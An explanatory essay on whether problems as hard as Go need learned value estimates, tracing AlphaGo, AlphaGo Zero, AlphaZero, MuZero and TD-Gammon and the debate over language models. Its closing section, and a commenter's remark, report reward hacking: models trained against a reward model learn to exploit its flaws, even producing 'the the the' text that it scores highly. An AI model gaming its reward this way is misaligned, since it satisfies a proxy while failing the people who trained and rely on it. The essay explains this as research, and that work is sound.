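# Do problems as hard as Go require an AI that learns its own value estimates, or can models trained on human text solve them?

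## What the question asks

Go is a board game from China in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures enemy stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Computers played it badly for decades. Then AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, won all five games of a match against the European champion, Fan Hui, as Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) reported in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. A later version beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion. AlphaGo had played millions of games against itself and learned from the results to estimate who was winning partway through a game.

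Language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict text, most of which people wrote. Some researchers, including David Silver, a lead developer of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, think the hardest problems need a system that judges its options by its own experience. Others think a model built on human text can solve them, usually with further training on results that a computer can check.

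The two approaches overlap, because AlphaGo and the leading language models of 2026 both combine imitation of people with trial and error. AlphaGo's first network learned to predict the moves of expert human players. The language models train on human text and then go through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training makes whatever led to a good result more likely. In *Eric Jang* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI researcher Eric Jang, who had just rebuilt AlphaGo on his own, compared this stage directly with AlphaGo's way of learning. The disagreement is about which of these methods a hard problem requires.

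### Why the chess method failed in Go

In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It searched about 200 million positions a second and scored positions with a formula that people had tuned by hand.

In tree search, the program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so builds a tree of possible games. If it could follow every branch to the end, it could work backwards from the wins and losses to find the best move. With *b* legal moves per turn and *d* turns per game, the full tree holds about *b* to the power *d* sequences of moves. Silver and colleagues estimate roughly 35 legal moves per turn and 80 turns per game for chess, which gives about 10^123 sequences, and roughly 250 moves and 150 turns for Go, which gives about 10^360.

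No computer can search the full game tree of chess or Go, so size alone does not explain why computers mastered chess first. A chess program looks a limited number of moves ahead, then uses a formula to score the position it has reached. If the formula is good, the program does not need to look many moves ahead.

In chess, a simple first formula for judging a position is to count the pieces. Counting stones or territory in Go is much less informative, because a player who is behind in territory often has the better strategic position. Gelly and colleagues (2012) reported in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* that even the best formulas judged Go positions at a beginner's level.

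Müller's *Counting the Score* describes the scoring formula in his Go program, Explorer. The formula divided the board into zones, gave each point a weight between +1 (certainly Black's) and −1 (certainly White's), and added up the weights. The paper also lists the formula's weaknesses. A move that gives stones a sturdy shape or guards against a hidden threat barely raises the score and can seem to lower it, so a program that counts only territory plays greedily and spreads its stones too thin. Two corners can each be safe for White when judged separately, but a single Black move can threaten both and destroy one.

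In Müller's best example, which concerns risk, Black can either launch an all-out attack that may succeed or end in a large loss, or play a quiet defensive move. The quiet move is right if Black is comfortably ahead on the rest of the board, but the attack is the only chance if Black is behind. A program that maximises its expected score cannot choose correctly in both cases, whatever number it assigns to the attack. Müller concluded that a program has to assess the probability of winning, which depends on the whole board.

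Programmers tried to cover such cases with more rules. Modern Descartes' *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025), a history by someone who had worked on a replication of AlphaGo's successor, reproduces some of the scoring code of GnuGo, a well-known program of that period. The code is full of hand-picked constants, such as a "splitting bonus" of ten points for each enemy group after the first. GnuGo had separate modules for invasions, openings, endgames and capturing races, yet it played no better than the bottom quarter of casual players. Modern Descartes points out that Deep Blue's formula was hand-tuned too. Hand-tuning was good enough in chess for a fast search to compensate for its errors, but not in Go.

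From 2006, programmers worked around the missing formula. To judge a move, a program played out the rest of the game many times with partly random moves and counted its wins. If it won 60 of 100 such games, the move scored 0.6. The program then spent more of its time on the moves that were scoring well. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, raised programs from weak amateur to strong amateur play on the full board. It did not produce a formula for judging who was ahead in an unfinished position. When Silver and colleagues wrote their paper, people still commonly believed that such a formula was infeasible for Go.

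### What makes a problem as hard as Go

People usually measure Go's difficulty by the number of possible positions. Gelly and colleagues put it at more than 10^170, compared with 10^47 for chess. Tromp and Farnebäck later computed the exact number of legal positions in *Combinatorics of Go* (2016). It is about 2.08 × 10^170, and the Chessprogramming wiki lists all 171 digits.

A large number of possibilities alone does not make a problem hard. A list of 110 names can be arranged in more than 10^170 different orders, yet any computer can sort it in an instant because comparing two names shows which belongs first. Go has no such test for individual moves. As Jang told Patel, no move earns anything by itself, and the players learn who won only at the end. Gelly and colleagues note that a stone placed in the opening can decide the game hundreds of moves later. So a program faces an enormous number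 of options, gets one piece of feedback per game, and has to work out which of its moves were responsible for the result.

Other features of Go make it unusually convenient for a machine.

- The rules are exact and short, chance plays no part, and both players see the whole board.
- A computer can simulate the game perfectly and at almost no cost, so a program can play as many games as its owners have computing time for.
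- A computer can check the outcome exactly. Human players stop when they agree on who owns what, which is hard to automate, so Go programs use a version called the Tromp–Taylor rules. Under these a program keeps playing where people would have stopped, and then simply counts.
- White receives a bonus, usually 7.5 points, for moving second. Because of the half point no game ends level, and every game a program plays against itself has a winner to learn from.

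Go's free simulator matters because it is also a source of data, as a commenter explained on *Planning in LLMs*, an essay that compares AlphaGo with language models. The simulator contains the whole tree of possible games, and there is nothing to Go outside that tree. A program that searches more of it therefore acquires new data about Go, so in this special case computing power and data are the same thing. Feedback from one language model to another doesn't add data in this way, because the model that gives the feedback can pass on only what it already contains. The commenter expected the model in training to end up exploiting the weaknesses of the one that judges it.

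Whether another problem is "as hard as Go" depends on both lists. Proving a theorem in a formal language is difficult in much the same way, because the possible steps are endless and a promising start may lead nowhere. It also shares some of the convenience, since a proof checker (a program that tests every step of a finished proof) gives an exact verdict. But while every game of Go has a winner, a thousand attempts at one theorem can all fail and score zero, with nothing to distinguish the better attempts from the worse.

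Modern Descartes likens digital assistants, self-driving cars, robotics and theorem proving to Go, saying that all have a huge space of solutions and some fuzziness in what counts as a good one. The comparison holds for the space of solutions but is weaker for the fuzziness, because in Go only the unfinished positions are fuzzy and the final count is exact. Much real work, such as giving a helpful answer or choosing a wise policy, has no such count. A problem of this sort can have fewer options than Go and still be harder for AlphaGo's method, which relies on millions of quick attempts and a reliable verdict on each.

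### The terms

A handful of terms recur throughout the subject, and each has a simple counterpart in Go.

- A *policy* is the part of a system that says how likely it is to choose each available action. Shown a Go board, a policy might give 40% to a move in the corner, 25% to a reply next to the last stone, and small shares to the other legal moves.
- A *reward* is the score a system receives for an outcome. AlphaGo received +1 for a won game, −1 for a lost one, and 0 for every move before the end.
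- A *value estimate* is a number that predicts how well things will turn out from an unfinished position or a partial solution, and a *value function* gives one for every position. On AlphaGo's scale, a position from which a player wins eight games in ten has a value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.
- *Imitation* means training a model to reproduce the choices found in a set of examples, usually human ones. AlphaGo's first network learned in this way from 30 million positions on an online Go server.
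- *Self-play* means training on games that a system plays against copies of itself. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, began with random moves and had no other games to learn from.
- *Reinforcement learning* means trying actions and making those that led to higher reward more likely. After a win, the simplest version makes every move the winner played a little more likely, including the bad ones, and it takes many games for the errors to average out.
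- *Pretraining* is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next piece of mostly human-written text. The nearest thing in Go is predicting the next move in a record of a human game, and *Planning in LLMs* treats the two as the same training target, with moves in place of words.

Values and policies are closely related. Silver and colleagues define the value of a position *s* under a policy *p* as

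v^p(s) = E[z | s, p],

which is the average final result *z* (+1 or −1) when play starts from *s* and both sides choose their moves by *p*. A value therefore always belongs to some way of playing. The same position can be a sure win between professionals and a coin toss between beginners.

A system can use a value function to choose moves, or a policy to estimate values. *A New Way to Search Game Trees*, a commentary published alongside the paper by Gelly and colleagues, describes both methods. With an accurate value function, a program can try each legal move, look up the value of the resulting position and pick the best. With only a policy, it can play the game to the end and use the result, as the Monte Carlo programs did. So a system that never learned a value function can still estimate values by completing the task many times and averaging the results. This is slow, and it works only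 if the system can reach an outcome that can be scored. Anyone who argues that a system must *learn* its value estimates has to show why this substitute is inadequate.

### Five separate claims

People who say that hard problems need an AI like AlphaGo may be asserting any of the following.

1. Human examples set a ceiling, so that a model trained to imitate people cannot become better than they are.
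2. A system must learn from the outcomes of its own attempts.
3. It must learn explicit value estimates for unfinished work.
4. It must use those estimates in a tree search.
5. It must start without human data.

These are logically separate, but they are easy to confuse because AlphaGo Zero did all of them at once. Evidence for one may not bear on the others. For example, a language model that practises on mathematics problems and learns only from whether its final answers were right is learning from its own outcomes without value estimates. Another model might learn value estimates, use them during training to work out which steps helped, and then write its answers without tree search.

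The word "must" can also mean two things: that a system without learned value estimates will fail however long it trains, or only that it will need more computing power. Patel's comparison of simple reinforcement learning with AlphaGo's method supports only the second, weaker reading. A language model may write more than 100,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) before it reaches an answer, and simple reinforcement learning then has to determine which of them mattered. AlphaGo's search suggests a better choice at every move, so the problem hardly arises. This is a good reason to expect learning without value estimates and search to be inefficient, but it does not show that any particular problem is beyond such learning. A single hard problem solved without them would refute the stronger reading.

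The claim that a system must start without human data is false for Go if taken strictly, because the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had first trained on human games. Its supporters can still argue that human data holds a system back later on. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, announced that after three days of self-play the new program had won 100 games to 0 against the version that defeated Lee, and they attributed its strength to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". But AlphaGo Zero also merged two neural networks into one, dropped the random playouts and used a new training algorithm, to which Silver and Hassabis gave most of the credit. Because the two programs differ in so many ways, we cannot tell from the match how much of the gap came from leaving out the human games.

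## How AlphaGo and its successors learn to judge positions

Programmers could not write a formula that judged Go positions well, so DeepMind trained neural networks to do it. A neural network is a large formula that takes in numbers describing the board and outputs a prediction. Training changes the formula's internal numbers, called weights, to bring its predictions closer to a target. The network that judged positions was the last one DeepMind trained for the 2016 AlphaGo, and it depended on the earlier ones.

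### From human moves to a value network

DeepMind first trained a policy network to imitate strong players, using 160,000 of their online games. Silver and colleagues report that the network's top choice matched the human move in 57% of new positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. To play games out to the end quickly, they also trained a much cruder policy, which matched only 24.2% of human moves but took 2 microseconds to pick one instead of 3 milliseconds.

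Self-play came next. A copy of the policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, so that it would not adapt only to its latest habits. After each game, training changed the weights at every move in proportion to

z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

Here *z* is +1 if the player who made the move went on to win and −1 otherwise, *p(a|s)* is the probability the policy gave to move *a* in position *s*, and *ρ* stands for the policy's weights. The derivative is the direction of change in the weights that makes the move more likely. When *z* is −1, the weights change in the opposite direction, which makes the loser's moves less likely.

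After one day of this training, about 1.3 million games, the new policy beat the imitating one in more than 80% of their games. It won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, although Pachi simulated 100,000 games before each move and the policy network did not look ahead. This first round of training used the results of the program's own games and no value estimates. In a second pass, Silver and colleagues replaced *z* with *z* − *v(s)*, the result minus the value network's prediction, so that winning from a position already predicted to be a win counted for little. They report that this gave "a small performance boost".

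The value network has nearly the same design as the policy network but outputs a single number, *v*, which predicts the game's result, *z*. Training reduces the squared error (*z* − *v*)². When Silver and colleagues trained the network on complete human games, it memorised their results, and its error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so a network can lower its error by recognising the game instead of judging the position.

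To fix this, they generated more than 30 million new games and kept one position from each. For each game, the computer drew a random move number of up to 450. The imitating policy played the opening up to that point, the computer made one completely random legal move, and the stronger self-play policy finished the game for both sides. The position just after the random move went into the training data, together with the game's eventual winner. The opening and the random move made the positions varied, and the strong policy's play to the end gave a sample of what each position was worth when both sides played well. The error was now 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions.

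A single evaluation by the value network was almost as accurate as averaging the results of many games played out by the strong policy, and it used 15,000 times less computation.

### The four steps of the search

AlphaGo chose its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, guided by the networks' outputs. The search starts from the current position and builds a tree through thousands of simulations, each with four steps.

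1. *Selection.* Starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising move at each branch until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. *Expansion.* It adds a new position there, and the policy network assigns a probability to each legal move.
3. *Evaluation.* It estimates who is winning in the position it has reached. The 2016 program averaged two estimates with equal weight, the value network's prediction and the result of one quick playout by the crude policy.
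4. *Backup.* It goes back up the path it took, adds one visit to every move on the path and updates each move's average value.

At every branch, "most promising" means the move with the largest

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

- *Q* is the average value of the positions that simulations have reached through this move.
- *P* is the probability the policy network gave the move.
- *n* is the number of simulations that have tried the move.
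- *N* is the number of simulations that have tried any move from this position.
- *c* is a constant that programmers set. A larger *c* makes the search explore more.

The term after *Q* is a bonus for moves that the policy gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as *n* grows, so in the long run the choice of move depends on *Q*.

Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position, *c* is 1.5, and values run from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Most human players would choose move A. Move B looks odd but did well the one time the search tried it.

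| | P | Q | n | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.60 | 0.52 | 60 | 1.5 × 0.60 × 10 / 61 ≈ 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Move B | 0.02 | 0.60 | 1 | 1.5 × 0.02 × 10 / 2 = 0.15 | 0.75 |

The next simulation tries move B, which a human would rarely play. The policy rates B thirty times less likely than A, but the search has also tried B far fewer times, so the two bonuses are almost equal and the difference in *Q* decides the choice. If the second simulation of B goes badly and its average falls to 0.45, its score drops to about 0.55 and the search returns to A. If B's average stays at 0.60, the search keeps trying B, which eventually overtakes A.

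When its search time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. This is safer than playing the move with the highest *Q*, because one overly high evaluation can inflate the average of a move the search has hardly examined. The rule depends on trying the same moves repeatedly, which is one reason it is hard to apply to language.

Silver and colleagues used the network that imitated people for *P*, even though the self-play policy was the stronger player, because the full program played better with it. They suggest this is because people consider a varied set of good moves, while the self-play policy concentrates on one. The value network, however, gave better results when trained on the self-play policy's games than on the imitating network's games.

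AlphaGo's developers also tested how much each part contributed, using Elo ratings, where a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games. The complete program on one machine scored 2,890. It scored 2,416 without the value network and 2,177 without the playouts, and the policy network scored 1,517 without any search. The best rival program, Crazy Stone, scored 1,929. So the policy network and old-fashioned playouts were enough to beat every earlier program, and playouts alone evaluated positions better than the value network alone. The program with both was much stronger, winning at least 95% of games against the other versions.

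### Move 37

On 10 March 2016, AlphaGo won the second game of its match against Lee Sedol with several moves that surprised the expert commentators, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). The most famous was move 37. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, whom AlphaGo had beaten the year before, said on Google Arts & Culture that the figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations.

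A probability that low almost removes the bonus. In the example above, giving move B a *P* of 0.0001 instead of 0.02 cuts its bonus from 0.15 to less than 0.001. B's score is then 0.60, so the search selects A. But each further visit to A reduces A's bonus, and after about a hundred more visits A's score also falls to 0.60. The search then selects B if B still has the better average. A low probability therefore delays a move without ruling it out, provided that the search tries the move at least once and the evaluation is good.

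The network that suggested AlphaGo's moves had learned from human games, so Fan Hui overstated the program's independence when he attributed move 37 to a way of playing "unencumbered by the tradition, theory, and teaching of human play". AlphaGo chose the move because its evaluation outweighed the low probability that network gave it. If the version that played Lee also used playouts to evaluate positions, as its predecessor did, the value network was only partly responsible for that choice. Humans can also find moves with odds of 1 in 10,000, which is the figure Google gave for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, the only game he won.

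### The AlphaGo Zero loop

The 2016 program was trained in stages, mostly in sequence, and used search only after its networks were finished. AlphaGo Zero made search part of the training, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Its single network has two outputs, the move probabilities *p* and the value *v*. Training starts from random weights and proceeds in a loop.

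1. The program plays games against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, and converts the visit counts into a set of probabilities *π*. In the first 30 moves of a game, a move with 960 of the 1,600 visits gets a probability of 0.6. After that the program simply plays the most visited move.
2. When a game ends, the program stores every position from it with two labels, the search's probabilities *π* and the winner *z*.
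3. Training adjusts the network to predict both labels, using positions from the latest 500,000 games.
4. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the self-play, and the next round of searches starts from better suggestions and better values.

The program adds random noise to the move probabilities at the current position so that every legal move has a chance of being searched. It played 4.9 million games in three days.

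Training minimises a loss, a number measuring how far the predictions are from the labels:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. If the network gives a position a value of 0.2 and the player to move goes on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term is a sum over all moves *a* and is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. If the search spreads its visits 70%, 20% and 10% over three moves and the network predicted 40%, 40% and 20%, the term is about 0.99. A perfect match would lower it to 0.80. The last term discourages large weights *θ*, which helps prevent memorisation. Its *c* is unrelated to the constant in the selection rule.

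Training the network to reproduce the search's output, a form of distillation, makes the network stronger because the search usually finds better moves than the network does by itself. The result of 1,600 simulations in one round becomes the network's first guess in the next, and another 1,600 simulations start from that guess.

The loop also gives each position its own target for the next move. To show why this matters, Jang asked Dwarkesh Patel to imagine two equally strong programs that play 100 games of 300 moves each. One wins 51 to 49 because it happened to find a single better move in one game. A method that copies the winner's moves gets that one useful example among thousands that teach it nothing. Researchers call the task of finding the moves that mattered credit assignment.

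AlphaGo Zero's policy training mostly avoids relying on a single result per game, so even a lost game can supply 150 corrected moves for the loser alone. Its value training still relies on that result, which every position in the game shares.

If the value estimates are wrong, the search carries the errors back up the tree and can end with worse moves than the network first suggested. Jang gave the example of programs that resign early in so many games that the network loses its ability to judge finished boards. He suggested playing 10% of games to the end. Silver and colleagues turned off resignation in 10% of AlphaGo Zero's games, but they did so to check how often the program resigned a game it could have won.

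Even with distillation, the network still plays better when it uses search. After a longer training run of 40 days, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The network alone was slightly weaker than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui.

### How good judgement spreads back from the end of the game

At the start of training the network's values are meaningless, so it is not obvious how searching with them could help. But the network can first learn to judge positions where the board is nearly full, even from bad play, because few continuations remain and the winner is usually clear. Jang found that a network could learn fairly good values from 50,000 games of random moves on a small 9-by-9 board.

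These value estimates for late positions then improve the choice of earlier moves. For example, Black may have two options in a position, one leading to endings that Black wins 90% of the time and the other to endings that Black wins 30% of the time. A program that cannot distinguish them picks each half the time, so Black wins 60% of games from this position, and the network learns a value of 0.6. Once the network can judge the endings, a search from the earlier position picks the better option. Black then wins 90% of games from there, and the network learns a value of 0.9. A search that starts ten moves earlier can use this corrected value.

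In this way, accurate judgement spreads from the end of the game to earlier positions. According to Jang, the middle game is the hardest part to learn because opening positions are nearly even and late positions are nearly decided.

### Learning from later estimates

AlphaGo Zero checks its value estimates against the final result of each game. An older method, temporal-difference learning, adjusts each estimate towards the next one. If a program rates its chances of winning at 0.60 and then at 0.50 after the following move, the method lowers the first estimate without waiting for the result. Silver and colleagues trace the method to Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which adjusted its scoring formula to bring a position's score closer to the score it found by looking a few moves ahead.

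The method's first great success was in backgammon. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, described a neural network that learned to play by estimating the expected outcome of each position. After every move, training changed the weights *w* by

α (Y[t+1] − Y[t]) · Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y[k], summed over k = 1 to t

*Y[t]* is the network's estimate at step *t*, and *α* is a small number that sets the size of each correction. The bracket is the difference between the new estimate and the previous one. The sum spreads the correction over all the estimates made so far in the game, where *∇Y[k]* is the direction in the weights that raises the estimate at step *k*. With *λ* = 0 only the latest estimate changes, and with *λ* = 1 every earlier one receives the full correction. At the end of the game the actual result replaces the next estimate, and over many games it influences the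 estimates for earlier and earlier positions.

TD-Gammon chose its moves without a policy network. After each dice roll, it scored the position that each legal move would produce and played the move with the best score for its side. Its weights started at random, and its first games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a human game. After 200,000 games, a version given only the raw board position played at a strong intermediate level, about equal to Tesauro's earlier program trained on expert games.

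TD-Gammon learned to judge positions from its own games, but the stronger versions also received inputs that Tesauro had designed by hand to express expert concepts. From version 2.0, the program also looked a move ahead. It used an existing theoretical formula to decide when to double the stakes. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point.

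A program can learn to judge a position from the game's final result or from its own estimate of the next position. The final result is always correct, but it is a noisy guide to an early position because a blunder 200 moves later can change who wins. The next estimate is steadier but may be wrong, and training on it passes the error back to the estimate before it. AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero all trained their values on final results.

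### AlphaZero and MuZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which applied the AlphaGo Zero loop to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero used the same loss for all three games and removed features that suited only Go. Chess has draws, so the value became an expected result between −1 and +1 instead of a chance of winning. AlphaGo Zero had made eight training examples from each position by rotating and reflecting the board, which leaves a Go position equivalent, but AlphaZero did not use these symmetries. It also skipped the 400-game test and always played with the latest network.

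In 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program that judged positions with a hand-made formula, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million. Learned judgement therefore helped even in chess, where people had written a good formula.

AlphaZero still needed the exact rules to look ahead. Its successor MuZero learned a substitute for them, as Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) explain in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after a move, to list the legal moves, and to recognise and score a finished game. MuZero has three learned functions instead:

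- one turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state;
- one takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward;
- one predicts the policy and the value from a hidden state.

The model is trained only to predict rewards, policies and values correctly, so its hidden state does not have to resemble a board. These predictions are checked over five imagined steps in each training example.

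Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested MuZero on 57 Atari video games, in which points arrive throughout play and a game can last half an hour. Waiting for the end would be slow, so MuZero returned to learning from later estimates. Its value target was

z[t] = u[t+1] + γu[t+2] + … + γ^(n−1) u[t+n] + γ^n ν[t+n]

The *u* terms are the rewards over the next *n* steps, *γ* is a factor just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less, and *ν[t+n]* is the search's estimate of the value *n* steps ahead. This resembles TD-Gammon's rule, except that a search supplies the later estimate. In the board games, MuZero still used the final result of the game as its target.

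MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength at Go and beat the previous best Atari program in 42 of the 57 games. To see what search contributed, Schrittwieser and colleagues retrained the system on Ms. Pac-Man with Q-learning, which learns the values of actions without search. This version improved more slowly and finished with a much lower score. Both versions learned value estimates, so the comparison is evidence for learning with search, though from only one game. Search during play mattered less on Atari than in Go. The trained network played Atari well with a single simulation per move, and the benefit of adding more levelled off at around 100.

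### What is the program's own

| Program | Human games in training | Rules for looking ahead | What the value estimate learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | None | Supplied | The next estimate, then the final result |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Yes, for the policy | Supplied | Final results of self-play |
| AlphaGo Zero | None | Supplied | Final results of self-play |
| AlphaZero | None | Supplied | Final results of self-play, including draws |
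| MuZero | None | Learned | Final results in board games; rewards and later search values on Atari |

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learn their own value estimates from the results of games they play. Nobody gave them a value for any position or a list of features to look for. The estimates also describe the programs' own play, so they change as the programs improve. The 2016 AlphaGo fits this description only in part, because its self-play policy began as a copy of one trained on human games, and its inputs included hand-made features, such as whether a move would win a ladder, a common capturing sequence that can run across the whole board.

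People still supplied a good deal. AlphaGo Zero was given the rules, the scoring method and the fact that the board is a grid with symmetries. Its designers took the network's structure from image recognition, chose tree search to look ahead and tuned the search settings automatically. Even MuZero, which learned to predict the consequences of its moves, trained on games in which the real rules determined which moves were legal and who had won.

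People also defined the reward, which determined what the value estimates measure. AlphaGo's reward was the same for a win by half a point as for a win by fifty, so its estimates measure the chance of winning and ignore the margin. DeepMind had trained the value network with White's bonus fixed at 7.5 points, and the network's judgement depended on that number. For this reason, Silver and colleagues kept the bonus when they tested AlphaGo in games that gave the opponent extra stones at the start, although such games normally drop it.

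## Arguments from principle

AlphaGo Zero learned to judge Go positions better than any person, but people gave it the rules and a reliable way to score each game. David Silver and Richard Sutton believe this kind of learning can also solve much harder problems outside games. They argue mainly from the difference between what a system can learn by imitation and what it can learn only by trying things.

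### The argument in steps

The full argument has four premises.

1. The hardest problems need ideas that nobody has had, so no human text contains the solutions.
2. A model that learns to imitate people, or to please human judges, cannot get beyond what people already know.
3. To get beyond it, a system has to try things and learn from a reward that depends on what actually happens, like the final score in Go.
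4. On a long problem this reward comes too late to show which steps were right, so the system must also learn to estimate how well it is doing along the way.

The conclusion is that the hardest problems need a system that learns value estimates from its own experience. The argument does not require tree search or training that starts without human data.

The first premise supports the conclusion less than it seems to. A new theorem is absent from all existing text, but its proof may combine known techniques in an order nobody has tried. A model could then find the proof using what it learned from human text, given enough attempts.

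### Where human data runs out

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human data will not be enough, for two reasons. First, developers have already used most of the data good enough to improve a strong model, or soon will. Second, existing data cannot include new theorems and scientific breakthroughs, because these lie beyond what people understand today.

They propose that AI systems should learn mainly from experience, meaning data that a system produces by acting and observing the results. This data improves as the system does, unlike a fixed collection of text. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes proofs in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International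 Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

Silver and Sutton also distinguish "human prejudgement" from what they call grounded rewards. An expert who reads a cake recipe and predicts the cake will be good is prejudging it. Someone who eats the cake and reports how it tastes gives a grounded reward, because the report depends on how the cake turned out. A system that learns from prejudgements cannot discover a strategy that its judges undervalue, which limits how well it can perform.

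They see the same danger in copying human reasoning. A model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits, and one trained on human thought from 300 years ago might have used Newton's laws. People got past each view by testing ideas against the world, which a system that only reproduces human thought does not do.

These arguments support learning from outcomes, but they don't show that hard problems require learned value estimates. Silver and Sutton say only that imitation "in isolation" is unlikely to be enough, and AlphaProof began with human proofs. They also count R1, a language model from DeepSeek, as an early success for learning from experience. Their definition of reinforcement learning includes a system that adapts to feedback during a single attempt without changing its weights, so a language model that runs a program, reads the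 error message and tries something else would qualify. They expect researchers to return to value functions, but they do not argue that hard problems are unsolvable without them.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that programs like AlphaZero mastered closed problems with one precisely defined reward but not open-ended ones. For open-ended problems, they suggest a network that chooses which measurements to reward for each user's goal, such as heart rate, sleep and step count for fitness, or exam results for learning Spanish. These measurements come from the world, but they only approximate what the user wants, since a student can raise an exam score without learning to hold a conversation. Silver and Sutton would use the user's satisfaction to correct the choice of measurements, which makes human judgement part of the reward again.

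### Whether an imitator can exceed its source

One objection to imitation is that a model cannot become better than the people it learns from. Another, easily confused with the first, is that predicting text is the wrong aim. A model could become better than those people and still be trained for the wrong aim.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, challenged the idea of a human ceiling in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) by pointing out that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. The writer picks 59 and 61, multiplies them and writes "3,599, 59, 61". To predict 59, a model reading from left to right has to factor 3,599. For large primes, factoring the product is far harder than multiplying.

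Predicting other kinds of text is similarly demanding. The results section of a scientific paper reports experimental outcomes that the scientists may have been unable to predict. A writer may spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Predicting people's errors also takes more skill than making them. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who can play a character's mistakes without being equally prone to them.

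Training on text therefore continues to reward improvement beyond the human level. This refutes the claim that a model must stop at human ability because people wrote its training data. Some chess models trained only to imitate have also played better than the players they learned from. But Yudkowsky's argument does not show how far a real model will get. He says that OpenAI's GPT language models will not factor large numbers this way. A commenter on his post agreed that one can infer little about the score a particular system can reach from the best possible score on a task.

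### Whether imitation has the wrong aim

A model that can predict a weak Go player's mistakes will reproduce them when it continues that player's game, even if it could have found better moves, because it was trained to match the player's moves whether or not they were good.

Sutton made a broader version of this objection in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). He said that a language model has no goal, because predicting the next token does not change anything in the world, and no ground truth, meaning nothing that settles whether it said the right thing. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so a system can check its beliefs about what to do. Sutton argued that a language model in conversation gets no such check and does not change when the user's reply is unexpected.

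Patel answered that a model can predict a user's reply if asked, and that models working on a mathematics problem often notice that an approach is failing and start again. This did not persuade Sutton, who counts something as a prediction only if the system learns when the prediction is wrong.

For pretraining alone, Sutton is right about the goal, because nothing in the training separates a good answer from a common one. However, he overstates the lack of ground truth. A model that predicts 57 after 3,599 is wrong about arithmetic as well as about the writer, and a model that predicts the wrong experimental result is wrong about nature. But it cannot choose a new experiment and learn from the result.

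The training objective also does not determine what kind of thinking a system does. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes this point by comparing AIs to people, who at one level of description predict their next sensation.

A model that starts with the wrong objective can learn from a better one later. AlphaGo's first network learned only to match human moves. It then became a much stronger player after a day of self-play in which the reward was winning.

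### An AlphaGo trained on opinions

Chatbot developers often follow pretraining with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, asked what would have happened if DeepMind had trained AlphaGo this way.

Karpathy (2024), in *RLHF is just barely RL*, describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would be applied to Go. Developers would show people pairs of Go positions and ask which they liked better. After collecting perhaps 100,000 comparisons, they would train a neural network, called a reward model, to agree with the average human judgement. The program would then learn to play moves that led to positions the reward model scored highly.

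Karpathy gives two reasons why this would fail. People's impressions of a position can be wrong, and the program would learn to satisfy them instead of learning to win. Worse, the program would soon find strange positions, unlike any that people had compared, that the reward model happened to score very highly. Karpathy says the same happens with language models. After too much RLHF, a model may answer with nonsense such as "The the the the the the" because the reward model rates it as excellent. Developers can add such cases to the reward model's training data, but the language model then finds others, so they stop the training early.

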